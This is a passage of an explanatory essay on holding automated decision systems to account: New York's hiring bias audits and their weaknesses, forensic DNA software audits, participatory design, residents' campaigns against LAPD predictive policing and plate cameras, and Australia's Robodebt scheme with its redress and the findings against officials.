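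Taken at face value, the audits show disparities. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The researchers also counted each audit's breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate results, and 23 per cent of these had a ratio below 0.8. In 41 per cent of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four fifths that of white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

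Wright and colleagues, who had found 13 reports in an earlier search, give a more reassuring figure. Of the 386 ratios they counted, 96 per cent were above 0.8. The two findings are closer than they look, because this figure is for individual ratios and the other is for whole audits. An audit that breaks its results down by sex, by race and by both can easily contain 20 ratios. If each ratio had a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, 56 per cent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

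The missing data make either figure hard to rely on. In 83 per cent of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Where an audit disclosed how many were missing, the researchers calculated limits like those in the example. For 70 per cent of the ratios, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, this fell to 28 per cent. Both percentages show how often a breach of the four-fifths rule could not be ruled out, not how many tools breached it.

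Some employers posted audits that had little to do with their own hiring. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the city's draft rules, describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". But the rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools sold by HireVue, seemed to share some results.

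Auditors may also use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports were based on such data. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which will make the results look fair to everyone, whatever the real tool does.

For tools that give scores, comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can hide disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25. Employers set their own thresholds, so the auditor would need to know each employer's threshold to calculate the interview ratio.

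An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so the smallest groups can disappear from the results. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares this rule with New York's census figures. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up about 0.04 per cent of the city's population. People of two or more races make up 3.4 per cent, but the men and the women among them each fall below 2 per cent, so an auditor can leave them out when combining race and sex. The rule has a statistical basis, since one more success in a group of five applicants raises the selection rate by 20 percentage points. An auditor could instead publish the counts with a warning or combine several years of data.

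Despite these weaknesses, some companies presented their audits as showing that their tools had no problems. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, coloured every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a failing grade. Researchers call this audit-washing, which means using an audit to suggest that a system is sound, or its owner accountable, when the audit does not show it. It need not be deliberate, since a personnel manager who reads "passed" may sincerely believe that the software is fair.

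### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the first 50. The other 950 applicants lose their chance because of the ranking, but the employer can say that the law doesn't apply because the recruiter weighs experience and references just as heavily.

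Outsiders cannot check that claim. If a careers page has no audit, the company may be breaking the law, using software that falls outside the law's definition, or using no hiring software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could not treat the lack of audits as evidence of wrongdoing, and a regulator that waits for complaints has the same problem.

Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of a covered tool and its omission of disability, pregnancy and age. The law covers only race and sex, though employers have long discriminated on those other grounds too. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that a dishonest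 company could choose whichever data made it look good.

The law also gives companies a reason not to publish audits. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives its critics evidence, while one that decides its tool is exempt publishes nothing and runs little risk. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software as a whole look fairer than it is, though nobody has the data to test that.

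### The regulator's turn to answer

The law's clearest example of accountability concerns the agency that enforces it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called enforcement "ineffective". The agency relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

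The agency had to explain itself, and it agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, such as training its staff and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. This fits Bovens's definition well, since the Comptroller was the forum, the agency was the actor, and the review changed what the agency promised to do. However, no employer had to justify a ratio during the review.

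Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for data-heavy investigations. Algorithmic decision-making is among the agency's priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in warning their clients, but the agency does have more resources. More inspections could produce more and better audits, but the agency still couldn't act on a low ratio, because the law doesn't forbid one.

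### DNA software and a standard that is hard to fail

A more demanding standard may not be enough for New York. A study of software used in criminal trials suggests that a standard's wording matters as much as how demanding it is. When a sample from a crime scene contains DNA from several people, American forensic laboratories often use software to calculate how well the sample fits the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to it. One such product, STRmix, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Before using the software, a laboratory must test it to find out which kinds of sample it can handle reliably. In 2020 a standards body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests.

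*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits and compares five of them with the standard. All five could be read as compliant, but none fully achieved the standard's aims. For example, the analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong number can distort the result. In one audit by New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples with DNA from five people. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number, which an analyst working on a real case would not know.

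The medical examiner's report also claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain faulty results, but it included no test of whether analysts did. In Colorado, the software's developer appears to have carried out at least part of the audit. None of the five audits used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use, though setting such limits was a main purpose of the audits.

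The standard allowed all this because many of its requirements were vague. Laboratories had to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with very little testing. They had to evaluate whether their samples suited the software's intended use, but they didn't have to state that use. Jin and colleagues therefore accepted any passage that claimed the samples were suitable.

The researchers chose the most permissive reading of the standard to find out how much it would allow, and a strict inspector might have failed some of the audits. Three of the five audits predate the standard, and only one is presented as complying with it. The sample is also small. The researchers would expect about 100 such reports, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix, but the public collection contained only these five.

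In one federal case, the judge still counted the software's compliance with the standards in favour of admitting its results. But a good audit can also set definite limits for judges to apply. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range in which the laboratories had shown that it worked.

### Audits that nobody commissions or publishes

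In much of the world, hardly anyone audits these systems. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in ten years, and between ten and fifteen on the strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms.

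The total depends a lot on what counts as an audit, since the paper also describes more than two dozen lighter assessments that it does not count. Eticas, which published the paper, carries out audits and would benefit if more funders required them, as the paper recommends. But even if the true number were several times higher, the great majority of public systems would still have had no published independent examination.

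Eticas's own experience shows that an audit is not enough. In 2019 and 2020 it examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk, which scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. The auditors concluded that in practice the system detected poverty, much as Eubanks had said of the tool in Allegheny County. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it has never been published, and neither has their later audit of a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies. The paper describes both audits without naming the countries, so citizens there cannot use the findings to question their governments.

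Outsiders who try to audit a system without permission may be unable to complete the audit. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link records about people, but could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

A court has more power. In Buenos Aires, two civil society organisations brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system that the city was allowed to use only to find fugitives. The court ordered technical examinations, which showed that officials had used the system to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. The system was ruled unconstitutional in 2022.

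Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication, more than regulation, turns an audit into accountability. Their two unpublished reports support the view that publication is necessary, since nobody can act on a report they cannot see. But publication has not been enough in New York, where employers have published more than a hundred audits and nobody has had to respond to them. The examination in Buenos Aires ended the system's legal use because judges had asked for it in order to decide a case.

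### Whether audits help or get in the way

A serious objection to relying on audits is that they leave much of the work to the people with the fewest resources. In New York, a rejected applicant has to find out that software scored her, find the audit and understand a table of ratios that may not be based on data from the employer's own applicants. To complain, she must reach the right agency, which most of the Comptroller's test callers failed to do. Experienced researchers needed more than a year to collect the documents. The company, meanwhile, chooses the auditor, supplies the data and decides whether the law applies.

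Audits can also protect a system from criticism that has nothing to do with measurement. A company that has paid for a favourable report will find it easier to dismiss someone who thinks no machine should judge applicants' personalities. The public may think the matter is settled too. When the New York law took effect, news reports said companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist, although the law required no such proof.

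Defenders of audits can answer that an audit can only give a forum information and shouldn't be expected to do the forum's job. On this view, the New York audits are disappointing mainly because there was no forum to use them. The DNA cases and the Buenos Aires ruling support this view, since in each a judge needed the technical findings to reach a decision. Without them, the judges would have had to take the owner's word.

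The defence explains convincingly what audits are for, but it does not justify every audit. A poor audit can leave a forum worse informed, for example when a judge treats compliance with a vague standard as a sign of reliability. The burden on applicants also depends partly on how the rules are designed. If employers had to send their audits to a regulator before using a tool, applicants wouldn't have to hunt for them.

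### Conditions for a useful audit

The auditor needs to be independent of the company, and hiring an outside firm does not guarantee this if the company can switch to a more lenient one next year. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that in finance, public bodies such as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect the auditors themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and limits how long one firm can audit the same platform, though the limit is a generous ten years in a row. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for New York's bias audits, suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems. That would cost far less than inspecting every tool, and companies could not know in advance whether theirs would be chosen.

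Even an independent auditor can do little without access. New York's law does not specify what an auditor must be allowed to see, and auditors mostly depend on data from the company they are auditing. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can submit their own inputs and observe the outputs. An auditor of hiring software could then submit the same CV twice, with and without a two-year gap for childcare, and compare the scores, and the company would not have to reveal its code. But such tests cannot show why the company built the tool as it did, or whether it ignored warnings from its staff, so the auditor needs documents and interviews too. The auditor also needs past records, because invented CVs do not show who actually applied.

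An audit standard should make it possible for a system to fail. Abeba Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim, and Jin and colleagues adopt this definition. New York's law requires a measurement but sets no expectation for the result. A better rule would state the threshold, the minimum testing, who must do it, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

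Who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome of an audit. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. In the earlier example of 50 men and 40 women, if the law presumes that the tool is fair, the tool passes, because the gap could be due to chance and the auditor cannot show otherwise. If the employer has to show that the ratio is reliably at or above 0.8, the tool fails, because the true ratio could easily be lower. Legislators should choose the presumption openly, since otherwise each auditor will choose one.

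Published audits should be easy to find and hard to alter. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a common format that computers can read, and a ban on overwriting old reports. They also want auditors to explain whose data they used and to show how far missing data could change the results. A finding about a tool in general should not be treated as a finding about the employer that posted it.

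Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit before they use a tool, and that the agency visibly penalise those who don't. New York could also require an employer with a ratio below 0.8 to explain it to the Commission on Human Rights within a month, and to suspend the tool if it has no good explanation. An automatic ban would be simpler, but it would tempt companies to choose whichever data or cutoff produced a ratio of 0.81. The Commission would question those choices if employers had to explain their figures.

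## Giving affected people a say that counts

Job applicants in New York had no part in choosing what the city's bias audits would measure. Many organisations do ask people for their views on systems that will affect them. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish two reasons to ask. One is that the system may work better, since claimants may know, for instance, that banks take three weeks to send statements when the benefits office allows only two. The other is that including people in decisions that affect them is right in itself.

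An office that consults claimants only to improve its software can take the advice it likes and stop listening once it has learned enough. Critical scholars rely mainly on the second reason for giving claimants a say, which makes them part of the forum the office answers to, so it owes them an explanation. Bovens objects to counting consultation as accountability because nobody has to justify anything. That objection is much weaker if officials have to reply.

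Roewer-Despres and Berscheid (2020), in *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration*, apply this standard to their own earlier proposal, which would have required developers and deployers to file documents setting out their responsibilities and allowed people to appeal decisions. They later saw that the scheme only made firms think about affected people. Nobody had to consult these people, and they could not question whether to use AI at all. The two now want affected people involved from the first plans until the system is retired.

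### From being told to being able to stop it

The least an organisation can do is tell people that software will assess them, as New York's hiring law requires. A candidate who knows this can complain, apply elsewhere or ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer her one.

People who are consulted can give their opinion without changing the decision. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients advised the city to end Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

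People with the right to contest a decision about them can use it without waiting to be invited. Omega Young had this right in Indiana, but she won her appeal the day after she died. For the right to be useful, the office must tell the claimant what it decided and why, and someone with the authority to reverse the decision must hear her evidence quickly. EU data protection law lets people contest some decisions that organisations make by purely automated means. But if a caseworker approves each decision to stop a payment, the office may argue that the decision was not purely automated, even if the caseworker almost always follows the software.

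An appeal usually settles one case, so the next claimant has to start again. Houston's teachers achieved more, because the school district stopped using the scoring software after they went to court.

People have the most say when they can change or stop a system. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn came close to this when their landlord planned to install facial recognition at the entrances. Because the state regulated their rents, the landlord needed a state agency's permission. The tenants couldn't veto the plan, but they could raise objections with the agency before the system was installed. They did, and in 2019 the landlord dropped the plan.

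### Participation that is extracted or staged

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look more democratic than it is. They point out that people already take part in machine learning by doing work that it relies on. Photographers and low-paid online workers helped create ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that developers use to train image recognition. Anyone who picks out pictures to prove to a website that they are human may be labelling data too. People often do such work without pay or without having agreed to it.

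Consultation has problems of its own. Some cities require workshops with residents before they approve a building project, but the experts who run the workshops may ignore what residents say. In international development, agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their plans.

Sloane and colleagues prefer long-term partnerships that aim at justice, and cite the Brooklyn tenants' resistance as one example. They doubt that companies can manage such partnerships, because a software company makes money by selling one product in many places at little extra cost. A firm that had worked closely with claimants in one city would have to start again in the next, where claimants may have different problems.

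The paper is short and argues from examples, so it cannot show how often participation is staged. Delgado and colleagues provide figures from a review of 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| What participants could do | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Help to design the user interface, such as how the system explains its results | 80 |
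| Influence the model, such as the information it uses or its cutoff | 8 |
| Help to decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

In 68 of the 80 projects, researchers asked people about their preferences or values, for example through interviews and surveys, and in 57 of those 68 they asked only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects.

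The zero in the last row partly reflects how the reviewers chose the papers. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. But in the interviews, researchers in companies, universities and public bodies also said that people could often discuss how an organisation would use AI, though not whether it would. The review covers published research, so it doesn't show how much say people get in the systems that governments and companies buy. *The Right to AI* (2025), which examines nine participatory projects, also finds that many of them shared knowledge but gave participants little power.

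Some of the researchers defended modest efforts. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, but thought this better than nothing. That is fair if the organisers are honest about what the two hours are for. Claimants who spend an evening rewording a benefits office's letter may well make it clearer, but the office can't then say that they approved the fraud score it uses.

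Auditors seldom show that they have involved the people a system might harm. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who audit AI systems or do related work. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving those most at risk, 19 said it was critical, but only two provided documents showing they had done it. More may have done so, since few auditors shared any documents and several cited confidentiality agreements. The survey also did not systematically include community-led audits, where affected people probably play a larger part.

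Even when auditors listen to people, the company may not act on what they learn. Of 43 auditors, 28 said the organisations they audited had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. An internal auditor at a social media company described design workshops full of sticky notes and said, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

### How residents fought predictive policing in Los Angeles

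People can also organise to force a say in a decision. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, formed in 2011, opposes surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). It campaigned against two programmes the police used to predict crime. Under Operation LASER, officers kept a bulletin of "chronic offenders" to watch and interview. PredPol, commercial software developed by university professors working closely with the police, predicted where crimes would happen.

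The coalition argued that PredPol and Operation LASER both relied on data from racial profiling and made communities less safe. In its MoveOn petition, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, the campaign demanded that the police end both programmes and that the department's inspector general audit them. The coalition also sued the city for records about LASER and published a critical report in 2018.

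In March 2019 the inspector general published his audit. Nearly half the people in the bulletin had never been arrested for a gun crime, and 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*, the police had not kept good enough data to tell whether the programmes reduced crime. One critic complained that the audit had left out the harm to the people and neighbourhoods the police targeted.

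Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* describes the hearing that followed in April. Police chief Michel Moore agreed to stop using the bulletin but wanted to keep predicting where crime would happen, saying that giving up PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Dale Bonner, a member of the civilian board that oversees the police, asked why the department could not suspend the software while evaluating it. Graduate students objected that one of PredPol's creators had done the research the police used to justify it.

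The police stopped using PredPol a year later. In a memo reported by BuzzFeed News, Moore said he was ending it because of the city's financial crisis during the Covid-19 pandemic, not because of the activists' concerns. The coalition credits its own organising. Moore had an obvious reason not to credit his critics, but the spending freeze was real, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. The evidence that campaigning made a difference is stronger for LASER, because the police dropped the bulletin within weeks of the kind of audit that campaigners had demanded.

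The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition kept asking for documents after both programmes had ended. Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* reports that records released in 2021 showed how the programmes had reinforced racial bias in decisions about where to patrol. That year the coalition also sued for emails between police officials and PredPol's founder, which it had requested in July 2020 (Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, 2021).

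According to Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*, the police department announced a replacement for PredPol in the month it ended, a new approach that combined data analysis with "community policing". The coalition had wanted the police to stop using data to select people and places, but had stopped only two ways of doing so.

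### Number plate cameras in 2026

Similarly, in 2026 the coalition wanted the police to stop using cameras that read number plates, partly because immigration officers might get the data. In May it sued for records of the department's dealings with Flock Safety, which ran 138 of the cameras in the city. Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*, an article by a community organiser, reports that the lawsuit revealed a 2023 contract that was about to expire.

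On 11 July, the day it expired, the police announced that they had stopped working with Flock because of concerns about how the data was used. The coalition said the real reason was public pressure. Both explanations could be true, since pressure can make a department take an old concern seriously.

MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reports that the civilian board then accepted the inspector general's advice to install no new cameras and sign no new contracts until the city had sought more public comment and reassessed its suppliers. The police defended the technology, saying its alerts had led to 74 arrests and the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in two months of 2025. Recovering the vehicles benefits their owners, but the figures don't show how many the police would have found without the alerts.

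Residents could now comment, but the police were already negotiating a new contract with Flock, according to *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026). "Our demand has never been a kinder, gentler surveillance state," said an organiser in the coalition, who rejected the idea of a better contract.

In September the board approved a free three-month trial of cameras from another company, Axon. The elected city council then voted ten to four to take up the matter, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Councillor Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted an independent audit of how the police had used such data, oversight of data sharing, and tighter limits on who could see the data. MyNewsLA's *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026) reports that on 27 October the council voted nine to six to send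 the trial back to the board. The motion needed ten votes, so the trial went ahead.

In both campaigns, residents used public records, an official audit and public hearings to make the police justify a system. Each time, the police gave up a particular product but remained free to choose another. Campaigners who want to end a practice therefore need a rule that covers the practice, whichever company supplies the technology.

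### Who speaks, who works and who decides

It is often unclear who can speak for the people a system affects. One researcher's team started with people who were easy to contact and left out those the project was meant to help, the researcher told Delgado and colleagues. Other teams used stand-ins, including models trained on participants' choices so that people did not have to vote on every decision. Such a model can reproduce someone's preferences, but it gives that person no way to object to the question being asked. A group like the coalition is more independent of the police, but residents did not elect it.

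The benefits office could reduce this problem by drawing some participants at random from its list of claimants and letting claimants' organisations choose others. It would also have to look for people who had given up claiming, since they would no longer be on the list.

Officials are paid to attend meetings, while a claimant who takes part may lose wages or have to pay for childcare. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and paying them for work that improves a system. Payment could make some claimants reluctant to criticise the office, so it should not depend on what they say. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid add that without public records of earlier consultations, each community has to repeat work that others have already done.

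Affected people also disagree with one another. Bob Blumenfield, the councillor for the district where Los Angeles will try out the Axon cameras, said his constituents had been asking for them. His colleague Eunisses Hernandez said the cameras could put immigrant families at risk. They may both be right, because the cameras could help police recover a resident's stolen car while endangering a migrant who drives past. A district vote could not settle this fairly if the people at risk were few or could not vote. Organisers should therefore report who objected and what they stood to lose, as well as which view was more popular.

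Elected politicians have a good claim to the final decision because they answer to all the voters, including crime victims and taxpayers, and a small group of participants does not. This is a strong reason not to give every consulted group a veto, but it doesn't justify ignoring those groups. In Los Angeles, the same argument counted against the cameras, since most of the elected councillors voted to send the trial back to an unelected board. A reasonable division would leave the decision to elected politicians, require them to hear affected people and answer their objections first, and protect each person's right to contest a decision about herself.

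### Testing a participation process

Outsiders can judge a participation process fairly quickly by asking what participants could change, by when, and who had to reply to them. If the benefits office invited claimants to discuss its fraud software, the answers might look like this.

| Question | In a staged process | In a process that counts |
|---|---|---|
| What could participants alter? | The wording of the letter that tells people their payments have stopped | Whether to use the software, what it predicts, and whether payments continue during a check |
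| By what date? | After the office has signed the contract | At least a month before the minister decides whether to buy it |
| Who had to reply? | Nobody, though the office "welcomes all feedback" | The minister, in public and within 30 days, with reasons for each recommendation refused |

*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) points out that participants can hardly judge a system's effects during its design, because many effects appear only after long use. The office should therefore set a second date, perhaps six months after launch, when claimants can see the results and ask the minister to reconsider.

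The minister could still reject every recommendation, but her reasons would be on the record, where a claimant's lawyer, a journalist or an opposition politician could challenge them. The simplest check on the process is to find out what happened to the recommendation the office would have liked least.

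## Securing consequences and redress

Even a minister who publicly answers every recommendation may later oversee a system that wrongs people. Those people then need redress, such as correction or compensation. A government can provide redress or impose consequences on those responsible, either without the other. Both are unusually well documented in the case of Robodebt, the automated Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against benefit claimants, because courts, a royal commission, an anti-corruption body and the public service have all examined it.

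### How averaging invented income

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that claimants had declared each fortnight with their annual pay in tax records. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the declared income, the department asked the claimant for evidence that she had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if she could not provide it.

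Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. A man earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year but claims benefits for 13 of them and hides his pay.

| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Earned in each fortnight off benefits | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earned in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
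| Declared in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Annual pay in tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income that averaging assigns to each fortnight on benefits | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The software cannot distinguish these two people because their tax records and declarations are identical. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the income it wrongly attributes to the woman produces a debt of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. To clear herself, she needs her old payslips, which could date from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, the earliest the scheme covered.

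The scheme could have had equal error rates across groups and still produced unlawful debts. Suppose an auditor had found that it raised false debts against 20 per cent of honest claimants, whether they were men or women, born in Australia or abroad. The scheme would have passed a test of equal false positive rates. But the law required the department to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight, so any debt based only on averaging was unlawful.

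Some of these debts were unlawful even though the person did owe money. When the department recalculated them properly, some people owed as much as it had taken from them, or more. Those cases would count as correct in an error rate. Measurement could still have helped, since checking the software's averages against the actual earnings on a few hundred people's payslips would probably have exposed the fault within weeks. Comparing groups might have missed it, because the results could have been equal across them.

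### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving a settlement for the claimants, Beach (2026) writes that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the money from tax refunds and bank accounts.

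Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that income would be assessed as before. Once the scheme was running, the tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Its first-instance decisions on benefits were not generally published, so later claimants could rarely use earlier wins to support their own cases.

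The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began an inquiry in January 2017. The Ombudsman was the kind of forum that Bovens recommends, but officials misled the inquiry, and in April it reported that the scheme complied with the law. The department then resumed the scheme. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, and about a week later it conceded in court that it had no legal basis for the debt of Deanna Amato, a claimant represented by Victoria Legal Aid.

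### What the claimants received

Claimants had also started a class action in November 2019, which they settled in 2021 for about A$112 million, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. That is less than A$300 for each person from whom the government had recovered money. When they settled, the claimants' lawyers had not seen many of the documents showing what officials had known.

The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Accountability and justice* called for a royal commission, over the dissent of the government's senators. Australia got one only after the government lost the May 2022 election. The commission made thousands of documents public, and two claimants used them to challenge the 2021 settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were,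 and that they knew harm was likely or disregarded the risk.

The government settled again before the appeal was heard. Under the agreement Justice Beach approved in June 2026, it will pay up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme. People who repaid unlawful debts can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further proof. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe the money, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury and A$20,000 for some other kinds of harm.

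The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach writes that many such deaths have been documented. People who received a letter but no unlawful debt get nothing.

About 116,000 people had registered when the court considered objections to the settlement. If the whole fund went to them, each would receive an average of about A$3,800 after the litigation funder was paid A$35 million, but any money left over returns to the government. The 2021 settlement had not required people to register, and one objector pointed out that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise that they now had to. Another wrote that people in severe hardship had not been able to afford the medical help that would now prove their injuries. Beach said no sum could be adequate, but he thought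 the settlement was fair given the risks of a trial.

Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated October 2026). Someone who received an unlawful debt in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for full compensation. The class action's funder is still in court over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

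### What the officials faced

The royal commission found Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that three ministers repeated in their 2026 *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the warning about the law had disappeared. It found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The Northern Daily Leader quotes the commission's report as finding that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had known that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and had kept silent.

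The public service then held its own inquiry into 16 people and found that 12 of them had committed 97 breaches of the code of conduct, according to the welfare organisation ACOSS. The broadcaster SBS reports that Campbell committed 12 of these breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, 13, and that the inquiry did not name the other ten people. Former department heads had questioned whether the inquiry could investigate them, so parliament changed the law in August 2024, as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* explains. Campbell and Leon had already left, so the commissioner could not punish them, but they must disclose the findings if they apply for public service work. Campbell, who had resigned from a later post in July 2023, said she was being made a scapegoat, according to the Australian Computer Society.

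The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in a chapter it kept secret. In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate any of them. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a retired judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation that followed held its hearings in private and reported in March 2026, almost three years after the referrals.

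It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can compel people to speak may uncover more about what happened, but may also make punishment harder.

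Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, takes the anti-corruption report as clearing him of misleading Cabinet and says he relied on departmental advice that was wrong. But a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt, and the royal commission's main criticism was that he did not ask an obvious question. Three months after the anti-corruption report, Beach still called Robodebt "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility" and quoted that criticism at length. So many people were involved that each could blame someone else, which Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands.

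Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports a staff member's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the royal commission.

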